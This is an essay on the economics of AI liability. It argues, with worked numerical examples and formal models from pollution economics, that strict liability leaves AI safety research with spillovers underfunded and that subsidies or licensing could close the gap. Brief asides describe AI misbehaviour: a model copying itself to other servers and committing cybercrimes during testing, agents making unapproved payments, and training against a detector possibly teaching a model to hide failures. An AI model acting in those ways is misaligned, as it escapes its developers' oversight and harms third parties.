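# Why strict liability alone underfunds AI safety research that others can use

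## What strict liability makes a firm pay for, and what it leaves out

Under strict liability, a rule of accident law, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Some legal scholars and campaigners want to apply this rule to the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, reasoning that a company that must pay for its accidents will spend money to prevent them. Some of that money could go to safety research, which produces knowledge about how to make AI systems safe. This includes alignment research, which tries to make systems do what their developers intend, and interpretability research, which tries to explain a system's behaviour by what happens inside it. The findings can help every company in the industry, but under strict liability each company pays only for its own accidents.

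In a hypothetical market, five developers sell AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookkeeping with little supervision. Each developer's agents sometimes make payments that nobody approved, costing outsiders $40 million a year per developer. Under strict liability, each developer pays that $40 million. One developer spends $30 million on research and finds a training method that halves these failures. It publishes the method, and its four rivals adopt it.

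Over the next year, harm across the industry falls from $200 million to $100 million. The discoverer pays $20 million less in damages. The other $80 million in savings goes to four companies that paid nothing for the research. So a project that cost $30 million and prevented $100 million of harm has left the company that did it $10 million worse off.

The figures are arbitrary, and if the method kept working for a second year, the discoverer would come out ahead. But whatever the figures, the developer decides whether to start by comparing the project's cost with its own share of the benefit, here $20 million, rather than the full $100 million at stake. How much research goes undone as a result is a question for formal models. Strict liability still gives the developer some incentive, because with no liability at all it would save no damages by doing the research. The rule raises its reward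 from zero, but only to a fifth of the benefit.

### Why the rule works for precautions

A precaution is a step that makes one firm's own system safer, such as testing it before release. The economic case for strict liability is strong for precautions.

Suppose an accident with a firm's AI system would cause $100 million of harm. Without testing, the chance of an accident is 10%, so the firm's expected damages (the probability of an accident multiplied by what the firm would then have to pay) are $10 million. Spending $2 million on tests cuts the chance to 5%, which brings the total of testing costs and expected damages to $7 million. Spending $6 million cuts the chance to 3%, for a total of $9 million. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes will choose the $2 million programme. A planner who cared about the victims as much as about the firm would choose the same programme, because both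 would add the same testing costs to the same expected harm.

Under strict liability, the firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm. This sum is also the total cost to society. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the field, credits this result to Brown (1973).

The main alternative is negligence, under which the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires, a level called the due-care standard. If a court sets the standard correctly, at $2 million in the example, the firm will meet it to avoid damages. Strict liability and negligence therefore do equally well at inducing care, but they differ in how much of the risky activity takes place. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard pays only $2 million per system, though each system still imposes $5 million of expected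 harm on other people. Because the firm bears $2 million of the true $7 million cost, it will release too many systems.

This point about activity comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which assumes risk-neutral parties and a legal system that costs nothing to run. Shavell showed that when only the injurer's behaviour affects the danger, strict liability produces the right amount of both care and activity. One of his examples is taxi drivers. Under negligence, drivers who take due care don't pay for the accidents they cause, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the expected injuries to pedestrians, and people take fewer taxis.

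Strict liability also gives a firm reason to take care in ways a court cannot observe. Courts applying negligence can include in the due-care standard only what they can observe and judge, but under strict liability the firm pays for the harm it causes either way, as Shavell's 2005 survey points out. This matters for AI because much of what happens inside an AI laboratory, including research, is hard for a judge to assess. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects that courts applying negligence would consider whether a company used well-established alignment techniques, but not whether building the system was reasonable at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe. Strict liability gives the company a financial reason to consider that larger question itself.

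Shavell's theorem assumes that the probability p falls only with the firm's own spending, and that the firm would otherwise have paid for the harm this spending prevents. Testing fits these assumptions. The training method in the opening case doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The method lowers the accident probability at four other companies, and their damages aren't part of the sum that the discoverer minimises.

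### Why knowledge is different

Economists call something a public good when one user does not use it up for others and it is hard to keep users out. The two properties cause separate problems.

An hour that a safety engineer spends on one company's model is unavailable to every other company, but many companies can use the same finding. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) notes that using knowledge does not diminish it, which is a reason to share it. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) argues that when information costs almost nothing to pass on, any higher price excludes somebody who could have benefited from it. Information should therefore be free, but Arrow also observes that a price of zero gives nobody a reason to produce it.

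The other problem is that it is hard to stop people from using information they haven't paid for. Without legal protection, a single buyer can reproduce the information at little cost and destroy the seller's market. Legal protection is only a partial solution, because putting information to productive use tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow also noticed a paradox: buyers cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it without paying. This matters for the opening case, where one might expect the discoverer to sell its method to the four rivals. Strict liability gives the rivals a reason to want the method, but it does not make the method easier to sell.

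A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one firm's research gives to others who do not pay for it. Spillovers make the social return on research, which is its value to everyone including the firm, larger than the private return, which is its value to the firm alone. In the opening case, the private return is $20 million and the social return is $100 million, before costs.

Arrow expected the wedge to be widest in basic research, whose results serve mainly as inputs to further research. In his example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. The tests benefit everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. They also benefit the next inventor, who thinks of examining chemically related metals, and those who profit from what that inventor finds. No patent system could trace and bill all of them. Richard Nelson had made a related argument in 1959, in *The Simple Economics of Basic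 Scientific Research*. Basic research often proves useful far from the business of the firm that paid for it, so only a firm that operates in many industries can hope to capture much of the benefit.

In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson stood by most of what he had written earlier but thought that he and Arrow had both relied too heavily on the idea of market failure, as if universities existed only to correct market failures. He had also assumed that nobody could patent scientific findings, which turned out to be false, so the second property of a public good depends partly on what the law allows. Yet he remained convinced that patents on basic science are a bad idea, because progress needs many people trying competing approaches and a patent holder can shut them out. Similarly, a strong property right over an alignment method might well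 raise the reward for finding one, but it would also leave some AI systems running without the method.

Nelson came to see uncertainty as a deeper problem than he and Arrow had allowed. In many cases researchers had not even imagined what ended up happening, let alone given it a probability. This makes the liability calculation harder for research than for testing. A developer can make a decent guess at how many accidents another month of tests will prevent, but it has much less evidence for estimating how many will be prevented by research into how a model represents its goals.

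### Three kinds of safety knowledge

Safety research isn't a uniform commodity, and the two properties attach to different parts of it in different strengths.

Interpretability findings come closest to Arrow's basic research when they are general. A result about how neural networks of a certain type store information is useful to anyone who trains such a network, and much of its value comes from the further work it prompts. Once it is public, there is no practical way to charge for it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing research, stresses that exploratory work guides and complements the applied research firms do for themselves. Other findings are much narrower. A map of the internal features of one company's model may be free for all to read but of little help to a rival whose model has different features, so the spillover is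 small.

Evaluation methods, the procedures for testing whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency, do spread between developers. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its test results has to explain how it got them, and that explanation gives a rival most of what it needs to copy the test. Although the idea behind a test can be reused indefinitely, the specific questions may stop being useful, because a model trained on them can pass without being any safer. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to keep the questions private even when it publishes the method.

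Training recipes are the easiest of the three to keep secret. Like the other two, they remain just as useful when another company uses them. But a recipe is not visible in the finished product the way the shape of a new machine part is, so a company can use it privately for years. It leaks mostly through the people who know it. The discoverer therefore has a real choice about whether rivals benefit, and strict liability does not reward sharing. In the opening case, the developer saves $20 million in damages whether it publishes the method or keeps it secret, but publishing would also prevent $80 million of harm a year to other companies' victims.

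### A supporter's account of the limit

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, gives the clearest statement of this problem in the debate over AI. The limit he puts first in *The limits of liability* (2024) is that "liability alone is not an effective tool for solving public good problems."

Weil separates two market failures that people often conflate. The first is a risk externality, in which developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI while third parties bear most of the risk. Liability addresses this directly by shifting the cost back to the developer. The second is that alignment and safety research is a public good, which markets undersupply for the reasons Arrow gave. For this, Weil looks to prizes and other public subsidies, with private philanthropy continuing to contribute.

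In his 2025 article, Weil argues that strict liability leads companies to invest in precaution until another dollar spent on safety saves only a dollar, and he lists alignment and interpretability research among the possible investments. He leaves out his earlier qualification about public goods. The two positions are compatible only if the later one is read narrowly. Strict liability should increase research, since it gives developers a stake in their own accidents. But the claim that investment reaches the right level holds for testing and other measures whose benefits stay with the developer, not for research that others can use.

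### The Future of Life Institute's bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for American state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model as an abnormally dangerous activity. The common law already applies strict liability to such activities, which include blasting. Under the bill, victims would not have to argue that AI qualifies. Courts generally confine strict liability to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) objects to this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

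The bill is narrow in whom it covers. A "frontier AI developer" is a company that has carried out a training run above a threshold of computing work, provisionally 10²⁶ operations, and that controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The harm must also be very large:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
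- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Smaller accidents stay under existing law. The unapproved payments in the opening case would fall outside the bill unless they added up to a catastrophe.

The bill does not fund safety research or require developers to do any, and it gives no credit to a developer that publishes its findings. The Attorney General could seek civil penalties, but the bill does not direct that money towards research. The closest it comes to supporting research is exempting universities and independent suppliers of evaluation tools from liability under the Act, which removes a possible deterrent to their work but does not fund it.

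One clause extends a developer's liability along the "chain of development". A company can be liable for harm done by a model that another developer made by fine-tuning its base model. A company that releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) is liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving derived models. Such companies gain from research that makes derived models safer, but they still gain nothing when an unrelated rival applies the same method to its own model.

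The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, says the bill would give developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". That is a fair claim about each company's own models. But the bill's legal basis includes a finding that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, which implies that present knowledge is not good enough. Better knowledge would change that, but under the bill each developer would pay for it only to the extent of its own exposure to liability.

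Liability has other well-known limits. A firm may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it owes. A court could not trace some harms, such as the effect of AI-made misinformation on an election, to one defendant. Weil notes that a judgment against a foreign developer may be hard to enforce if it has few assets in the victims' country. These are serious problems, but the argument about research does not depend on them. In the opening case, all five developers can pay, every failure can be traced to the company responsible, and none of the developers is abroad, yet the discoverer still saves $20 million out of $100 million.

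## Formal models of safety research under strict liability

Economists have worked out how research falls short under strict liability, but for polluters rather than AI developers. Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen's *It's all in the Mix!* (2012) models two firms that must pay for the pollution damage they cause and can do research that makes pollution cheaper to prevent. Some of each firm's research also helps the other. A longer 2014 revision extends the model beyond two firms, and the published version appeared in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2015.

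The model does not cover AI, but pollution is a fair comparison because it harms bystanders rather than customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by governments, says that many of AI's potential harms likewise fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to invest in research that reduces them.

### Precaution and research in a two-firm model

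Each firm first decides how much research to do. Then, with the technology it has, it decides how much harm to prevent, which for an AI developer means choosing its level of precaution. Firm 1's technology, T₁, depends on its own research, r₁, and on its rival's, r₂:

T₁ = r₁ + σr₂

Here σ is the spillover rate, the share of a firm's research that benefits a rival as much as if the rival had done it. If σ is 0.5 and the rival spends $10 million on research, firm 1's technology improves as much as if firm 1 had spent another $5 million.

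Better technology lowers the cost of precaution. For example, an interpretability tool might take an hour to find a dangerous tendency that testers would have needed a week to find, so the developer can check for more such tendencies. Each further improvement in the technology helps less than the one before.

The model is easiest to solve backwards, starting with precaution. Once a firm has settled on a technology, it faces the same choice as in Shavell's analysis, so strict liability leads it to take the right level of precaution for that technology.

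This guarantee covers a firm's precautions but not the research behind them. If too little research leaves the firm with worse technology, precaution costs more and the firm takes less of it. More people get hurt than would with the right amount of research, even though no further precaution would be worth its cost given the technology the firm has.

### The missing term

Call a firm's spending on precaution plus the damages it expects to pay its accident costs. Let S(T) be the amount by which technology T lowers those costs, and S′(T) the saving from one more unit of technology. Suppose a unit of research costs $1. Under strict liability, firm 1 keeps doing research until

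S′(T₁) = 1

The planner also counts what the research does for firm 2, and continues until

S′(T₁) + σS′(T₂) = 1

The term missing from the firm's condition, σS′(T₂), is the rival's saving. Firm 2 would have paid for the harm in question, so firm 1 has no reason to care that its research prevented it. (Better technology also leads a firm to change its precautions, but this drops out of both conditions. At the best level of precaution, a small change costs as much as it saves.)

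The firm's condition doesn't contain σ. It fixes one level of technology, and the firm does whatever research it needs to reach that level after using what it gets from its rival. So as long as every firm still does some research, spillovers under strict liability alone lower research costs but don't change any firm's technology or make its systems safer.

### The subsidy that closes the gap

Endres and colleagues close the gap with a research subsidy, public money that covers part of the cost of a firm's research. The right subsidy per unit of research equals the missing term:

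s = σS′(T₂)

with the rival's saving taken at the optimum. A unit of research then costs firm 1 only 1 − s, so it continues until S′(T₁) = 1 − σS′(T₂), which is the planner's condition rearranged. With more than two firms, as the 2014 revision shows, the subsidy is σ times the sum of all the rivals' marginal savings.

When firms differ, the formula has the awkward consequence of giving a higher subsidy rate to the firm that is already better at research. In one of the 2012 paper's numerical examples, σ is 0.1, and a unit of research costs one firm 1 and the other firm 5. The best subsidy is 0.495 per unit for the low-cost firm and 0.051 for the high-cost firm, so the state pays about half of the better researcher's costs and 1% of the worse one's. This is because the better researcher's findings go to a rival with poor technology, which has a lot to gain from them, while the worse researcher's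 findings go to a firm that is already well equipped. Applied to AI, the formula would give the highest subsidy rate to the laboratory that is already best at safety research.

It also requires the government to know which firm is which. If the government must offer both firms the same rate, strict liability plus a subsidy can't reach the optimum. A follow-up paper, *Environmental liability law and R&D subsidies* (2015), finds that graduated terms may solve this problem by leading firms to sort themselves. The 2012 paper's remedy uses negligence with a technology standard, which is covered later under legal duties.

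### Five equal firms

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Five equal firms each spend r on research. With σ at 0.5, each firm's technology, T, is its own research plus half of its four rivals' total, and it saves the firm 20√T in accident costs. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

One more unit of technology saves a firm 10/√T, and under strict liability the firm stops adding research when this equals 1, at T = 100. All five firms do the same research, so T = r + 0.5 × 4r = 3r, and each spends $33.3 million. Each saves $200 million in accident costs and is $166.7 million better off after paying for its research.

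At that point, another dollar of research by one firm would save it $1 and each of its four rivals 50 cents. The total return is $3, but the firm gets only $1 of it. The planner continues until the total return falls to $1, so 3 × 10/√T = 1 and T = 900. Each firm then spends $300 million, nine times as much as before, and saves $600 million, for a net gain of $300 million.

The required subsidy is 0.5 × 4 × 10/√900, or two-thirds of research costs. Each firm pays $100 million of the $300 million it spends on research, and the state pays the rest, which totals $1 billion across the industry. The model treats the subsidy as a transfer that costs society nothing, although real governments have to raise the money through taxes.

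Spillovers also lead firms to cut their own research because they can use their rivals'. Suppose one of the five firms, out of conscience, spends an extra $10 million. Each of its four rivals responds by spending $2 million less, so research across the industry rises by only $2 million. The rivals' technology stays at 100, so none of them becomes any safer.

Endres and colleagues give an example, set under negligence, of the same reaction in reverse. The low-cost firm does 19.69 units of research instead of the 50.11 it should do, so the high-cost firm receives less help. The high-cost firm raises its own research from 0.48 to 3.50 units, which almost exactly replaces the help it lost.

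In the example, firms would be worse off if they could block spillovers and keep their findings to themselves. With σ = 0, each firm is $100 million better off, compared with $166.7 million when half of the research spills over. Each firm's research budget triples to $100 million, but technology remains at 100 because the firm now pays to discover what it could have learned from the others. A government that judged progress by safety budgets alone would therefore be misled, because secrecy would raise budgets without making any system safer.

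### How the gap grows

The size of the gap depends on the number of firms and σ. The table below uses the same saving curve and gives each firm its own accident costs.

| Firms | σ | Research per firm, strict liability ($m) | Research per firm, optimum ($m) | Net gain per firm, strict liability ($m) | Net gain per firm, optimum ($m) | Subsidy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
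| 5 | 0.1 | 71.4 | 140 | 128.6 | 140 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 300 | 166.7 | 300 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 500 | 180 | 500 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 150 | 133.3 | 150 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 18.2 | 550 | 181.8 | 550 | 82% |

Everything in the table follows from m = 1 + (n − 1)σ, where n is the number of firms. When all firms are equal, m is the total benefit of a dollar of research divided by the benefit to the firm that does it. With five firms and σ = 0.5, m is 3. The right subsidy share is 1 − 1/m.

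The gap in research is a factor of m², but I wouldn't rely on the square, because it comes from the square-root curve. If savings followed a logarithm, which flattens out faster, the gap would be threefold instead of ninefold. The subsidy share would be two-thirds in both cases. For equal firms, that share depends only on the number of firms and how much of their research spills over.

In the opening case of the five AI developers, sharing was full (σ = 1). The discoverer kept a fifth of the benefit, and an 80% subsidy would have made up for the rest.

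In the table, each new firm adds new accidents. If more firms instead divide a fixed market, research falls for a second reason, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws from the economic literature. Much safety research is a fixed cost that a developer pays once, however many customers it has, so a developer with a smaller share of the market benefits less from it. If the example's total accident costs are split among two firms, the industry does $833 million of research under strict liability. With five firms the total is $167 million, and with ten it is $45 million.

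### Who holds the uncounted benefit

In the five-firm example, a firm at the strict-liability outcome ignores $2 of benefit for every further dollar of research. If the rivals are strictly liable and able to pay, that $2 belongs to them. In the model, potential victims don't gain from it, because they receive full compensation for any harm they suffer. (That is easier to accept for lost money than for lost lives.)

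Without liability, the benefit of safer systems would go to everyone those systems might hurt, and these people have no practical way to fund research together. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that liability makes the problem much simpler, because "only developers need coordinate" instead of countless potential victims. This is an advantage of strict liability even if the rule doesn't produce enough research by itself. Five companies can meet and negotiate, and if each agreed to spend $300 million, each would be $133.3 million better off than if they acted separately under strict liability, without any public money.

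The firms would also be tempted to cheat. If four firms keep to the agreement and the fifth does no research, the fifth still benefits from half of the others' $1.2 billion. Its technology level is then 600, so it nets $490 million in savings without spending anything, compared with $300 million if it had kept to the agreement. Every firm has the same incentive, so an agreement needs a way to check what members spend and make them pay.

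Trout's point was about a scheme that combines liability with mandatory disaster insurance. Developers would buy the insurance from the government, at fees that rise with the risk their systems pose. He proposed the fees because few if any developers could pay for the worst AI disasters, and a developer has little reason to prevent harm it will never pay for.

If rivals can't pay damages in full, part of the uncounted benefit goes to the potential victims. Suppose half of every saving in the five-firm example goes to people whom the firms would not have compensated. Each firm then stops at T = 25 and spends $8.3 million on research, a quarter of what it spent before. An agreement among all five would raise each firm's spending to $75 million, which is still a quarter of the $300 million each that would be best for everyone, because the victims are not part of the agreement.

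A flat half is a simplification, because a developer can usually pay for small accidents but runs out of money in large ones. It therefore loses incentive mainly for research into catastrophes.

### Competition between developers

Endres and colleagues leave competition for customers out of their pollution model to isolate the effect of liability law. AI developers do compete, and a safety method that lowers a rival's costs may also help the rival win business. Unlike the firms in the model, a developer therefore has a competitive reason to withhold its findings.

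*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews models of AI races that add a prize for arriving first and a risk of disaster shared by all competitors. The prize can weaken the incentive to be safe. The shared risk could partly offset the missing term, since a developer that would suffer from a rival's disaster has some reason to want the rival's systems to be safer. The size of this offset depends on how much of the harm from a rival's disaster the developer expects to bear.

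Selling to customers lets an AI provider recover part of the benefit its safety work gives others, but probably not all of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider whose customers pay for access and bear the cost of safety failures. Safety work makes access worth more to these customers, so the provider earns some of the benefit through its fees. It may still invest too little, because the fees don't capture the whole gain. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophes.

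Market power can change the results even without spillovers. *The monopolistic polluter under environmental liability law* (Endres and Friehe, 2012) finds that a monopolist under strict liability always produces less than the best amount.

### Research that may fail

In the model, a given amount of research always produces the same amount of technology. Adding chance alone would not change much. If a firm and a planner both go by expected values, the firm still ignores its rivals' expected savings, which the planner counts.

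The fact that research often comes in large pieces matters more. In the opening case, halving the failures was worth $20 million to the discoverer and $100 million to the industry. Under strict liability, the discoverer would fund that project if it cost $15 million, but not if it cost $30 million or $90 million. The rule therefore leaves expensive projects with widely spread benefits unfunded, rather than shrinking every project by the same proportion.

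The subsidy works surprisingly well despite this. At 80%, the discoverer pays a fifth of the cost and receives a fifth of the benefit, so it goes ahead with any project that costs less than $100 million. If the government has the right rate, it doesn't need to predict what the research will find. The developer does need some idea, though, and Nelson's doubts about whether researchers can even imagine the outcomes of basic research apply fully here.

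Trout argues in a 2025 article that some AI safety research meets the conditions for a large shortfall. Companies have worked extensively to refine reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. But many experts doubt this will be enough for more capable systems, and call for designs that are safe from the start, which would require scientific breakthroughs. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, says we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of this exploratory work. I think the suspicion is reasonable, but Trout infers the shortfall from the features of the research and does not measure it.

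### Harm that a court can measure and trace

The model assumes that each firm pays for exactly the harm it causes. The 2014 revision notes that firms may expect to pay less, because victims don't always sue and courts misjudge the damage. This would weaken their incentives to take care and to do research.

The model also assumes that each firm causes separate damage, such as the noise or soot from a single factory. When several firms cause a harm together, strict liability no longer even leads them to take the right level of care, according to earlier work that the revision cites. This could become a serious problem when AI agents deal with one another. For example, one company's agent might pass on a false invoice that another company's agent pays without checking, even though either company could have prevented the loss.

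In the main model, a firm with better technology pollutes less. The revision also covers the opposite case, in which better technology makes extra pollution more valuable to the firm, so the better-equipped firm should pollute more. Similarly, an AI developer with good safety tools might give its agents riskier tasks. Strict liability with the right subsidy still reaches the optimum in this case, because the firm pays for the extra harm.

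### A spillover rate that nobody chooses

The last assumption is that σ is a fixed number, the same for every firm and project. In practice, developers influence it when they decide what to publish. In the five-firm example, if one firm keeps its research secret while the other four keep sharing, each of the four raises its spending to $40 million to replace the research it no longer receives. The secretive firm still uses half of their work, so it needs to spend only $20 million. It is $180 million better off, compared with $166.7 million when everyone shares, while the gain for each of the other four falls to $160 million.

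Strict liability can reward a firm for hiding its findings even when firms don't compete for customers. If all five firms do so, each gets only $100 million.

The spillover rate also differs between projects. Endres and Friehe's *Led on the Wrong Track?* finds that, in a model without spillovers, strict liability leads polluters to the best kind of technical change for society. That result isn't guaranteed when there are spillovers. Suppose a developer can pay for one of two projects with the same price. A map of its own model's features would save it $20 million and help nobody else, while a general finding would save it $19 million and save four rivals $10 million each. It will choose the map, and society loses $39 million of benefit. A subsidy at one rate for all safety research wouldn't change this choice, because it makes both projects cheaper by the same amount.

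Rivals also have some influence over σ. A company without interpretability researchers can't do much with a rival's interpretability paper, so a firm that cuts its own research too far may lose the ability to use its rivals' work. This limits how much firms can save by relying on each other, so the model probably overstates that part of the problem.

The government has to set the subsidy without knowing σ. Endres and colleagues observe that it would have to use an expected value, so its policy would generally miss the optimum. The five-firm example shows that the direction of the error matters. If the true σ is 0.5 but the government believes it is 0.25, it pays half of research costs instead of two-thirds. Before taxes, and counting the subsidy as a cost, the net gain per firm is $266.7 million, so the policy still achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement over no subsidy. If the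 government believes σ is 1, it pays 80%, and each firm spends $833 million on research that saves it $1 billion. The net gain is then $166.7 million, the same as with no subsidy.

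## When a firm can profit from its own safety research

In the opening case, the discoverer's training method saved four rivals $20 million each, and the discoverer received none of it. It might have profited by charging them for the method. Each rival is strictly liable for its own accidents, so each should be willing to pay up to $20 million a year. If the discoverer collected half of the rivals' combined $80 million savings, it would earn $40 million in fees on top of the $20 million it saves in damages, and its $30 million project would be comfortably profitable. It would break even if it collected an eighth.

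Fees would also reduce the subsidy needed in the formal models. If the discoverer collects half of its rivals' savings in fees, it keeps 60% of the total benefit, so the right subsidy falls from 80% of research costs to 40%. A developer can also earn from safety research by winning customers, undercutting its rivals or charging business users more for access to a safer model. If it could capture most of the research's value in these ways, the shortfall would hardly matter.

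### Licensing a safety method

Strict liability does create willing buyers for safety research. In *Incentives to diffuse advanced abatement technology under environmental liability law*, Endres and Friehe (2011) studied polluters that already have a better technology and can share it with others. Their incentive to share is exactly right for society under strict liability, provided the technology makes every further step of pollution control cheaper, but it is too weak under negligence.

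The rules can differ partly because an inventor can charge more for a licence under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose a new method would halve both figures for the earlier firm, which spends $2 million on tests and still expects to cause $5 million of harm. Under strict liability, the method saves the firm $3.5 million, which is also its value to society, so the firm would pay up to that amount. Under negligence, the method saves a firm that meets the due-care standard only $1 million of testing, and the inventor has nobody to charge for the $2.5 million of harm that the victims are spared.

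Endres and Friehe find that negligence may instead give the better incentive to share technology that makes light precautions cheaper and thorough ones more expensive. Training a model against an automatic detector of bad behaviour might be an example. It removes the obvious failures cheaply, but it may also teach the model to hide the others, making a thorough search more expensive.

Their main result supports the objection, but it concerns technology that already exists. By the time two firms discuss a licence, the inventor has already spent its research money, and the cost of that research gives the rival no reason to offer more. The inventor also needs a way to sell the method without revealing it before the rival pays, a problem Arrow identified.

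A patent is the standard solution, since it lets an inventor reveal a method and still forbid others to use it. This works well for a monitoring tool that the inventor sells as a product, but badly for a training method, because rivals can learn the method from the patent and use it inside their own data centres, where the inventor can't see them. A general finding about how neural networks store information may not qualify for a patent, because American law excludes abstract ideas and laws of nature, although Nelson found that the boundary can move.

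Even a patent that works can leave a safety tool underused. In *Market Power in the Eco-industry*, Endres and Friehe found that strictly liable polluters choose too little pollution control when they buy it from suppliers with market power. A patent holder can be such a supplier. Suppose it charges $50 an hour for a monitoring tool that costs $5 an hour to run. Developers will monitor only the tasks where an hour of monitoring prevents at least $50 of expected damages, though it would be worth doing for anything above $5. A flat annual fee would avoid this, but to set one, the seller would need to know roughly what the tool is worth to each buyer.

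Alternatively, the firm can keep the method secret and sell it to a rival under a confidentiality agreement. The rival will want proof that the method works before it pays. If the method prevents a common failure, the seller can let the rival use it for a year and take half of what the rival saves in damages. That might work fairly well for unapproved payments, because a year's accounts would show the difference. It would not work for a method that cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, because the rival would probably see no disaster either way and would have to rely on the seller's claim about what the method was worth.

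Hiring someone who knows the secret may also be cheaper than buying a licence. Trout points out that non-compete clauses are void in California, where much of the AI workforce is, and that AI start-ups' assets are mostly people and intangibles such as algorithms and tacit knowledge. He was discussing what victims could recover from a bankrupt start-up, but the same facts also limit what a start-up can sell.

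A rival will pay for a licence to safety research only to avoid damages that it expects to bear. Trout treats $20 billion as roughly the limit of commercial insurance. Cutting the yearly chance of a disaster that size by half a percentage point is worth $100 million a year to a company that could pay the damages in full, but only $25 million to one with assets of $5 billion. Trout thought, based on company finances in mid-2025, that the largest technology companies could pay such damages but many start-ups could not. The market for licences is therefore weakest for research that would prevent the most harmful disasters.

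### Safety that customers pay for

A firm can profit from some safety research without licensing it, because customers pay for it when they buy the product. Users dislike hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true, so a developer that reduces it can charge more or win customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. This suggests that reliability helps sell AI products, although several of the report's contributors sell insurance against such errors and so have a financial interest in the problem.

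The extent of this reward depends on who gets hurt and how often. In his 2025 article, Trout separates accidents that harm customers from accidents that harm outsiders, and small, frequent harms from large, rare ones. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can switch to a competitor, but a writer whose copyrighted work a model reproduces is an outsider with no subscription to cancel. Trout's example of a rare catastrophe for outsiders is a model that copies itself to other servers while its developer is still testing it, before it has any customers, and then commits several major cybercrimes.

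Market pressure therefore gives firms the most reason to prevent frequent failures that harm their own customers, and the least reason to prevent rare catastrophes that harm other people. Customers can learn about a failure that happens every week, and in the economic models Trout reviews, firms tend to take less care when buyers see less of a product's safety. Research into frequent failures also benefits the developer sooner. A developer that goes ten years without a catastrophe may conclude that its precautions are good when it has merely been lucky, whereas it would soon learn from weekly failures that they were inadequate.

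Trout relies mainly on theory, which gives no simple answer even for harm to customers. To take each other's customers, firms may spend more on safety than it is worth when their products are close substitutes, but firms whose products differ a lot behave more like monopolists and may spend too little. An improvement wins fewer customers if rivals can copy it, because customers have no reason to choose one product over another for a feature they all have. So the reward of winning customers also depends on keeping the research from rivals for a while.

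Commercial work on reliability could still help prevent catastrophes. A method that keeps an agent within its instructions might stop an unapproved payment today and an unapproved cyberattack by a more capable system later. It is hard to say how much of this work will carry over. According to Trout and colleagues, models have become more accurate, but their consistency and predictability have improved more slowly than their capabilities. The worst incidents have also become more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Customers wanted reliability throughout this period, but their spending wasn't enough to make it keep pace with capabilities.

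A developer has one commercial reason to care about rare disasters, including those caused by its rivals. Trout expects an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage the whole industry's reputation. But each developer is still tempted to leave the safety research to others.

### Safety as a cost advantage

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause outsiders, so a safety method that reduces this harm can give a developer an advantage over competitors. Suppose two developers have a million customers each. Serving a customer costs $60 a year, expected damages to outsiders add $40, and competition holds the price at $100. One developer then finds a method that halves the damages.

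If the discoverer publishes the method, both developers' costs fall to $80, competition pushes the price to that level, and the discoverer earns nothing from the method. If it keeps the method secret, only its own costs fall. It can then charge slightly less than $100, use its spare computing capacity to serve 250,000 of the rival's customers, and make about $25 million a year. The rival still serves its other 750,000 customers without the method, which causes $15 million of avoidable harm a year.

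Without liability, the $40 would not have been a cost to either developer, so the discoverer would have had no financial reason to look for the method or to hide it. Strict liability creates both incentives, so it can both increase research and reduce sharing.

In this example, a licence would work better than secrecy. With a fee of just under $20 per customer, the rival's costs would stay at about $100, and so would the price. The discoverer would make about $40 million, and both companies would use the safer method. The discoverer would have reason to hide the method only if it couldn't rely on a licence because of the earlier problems of proof, undetected copying and departing staff. Making safety methods easier to license would therefore reduce secrecy and raise the reward for research.

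*Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law* (Endres and Friehe, 2012) examines two competing firms that invest in better ways of taking care. Under strict liability, each firm invests partly to influence what its rival does next, a pattern the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole described in 1984. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a firm with lower costs can expand and lead its rival to cut back, which gives each an extra reason to invest. If they compete on price, lower costs can provoke a price war, so a firm may invest less. AI developers commit to computing capacity years ahead and also cut prices, so it is unclear from the theory whether rivalry raises or lowers their safety research.

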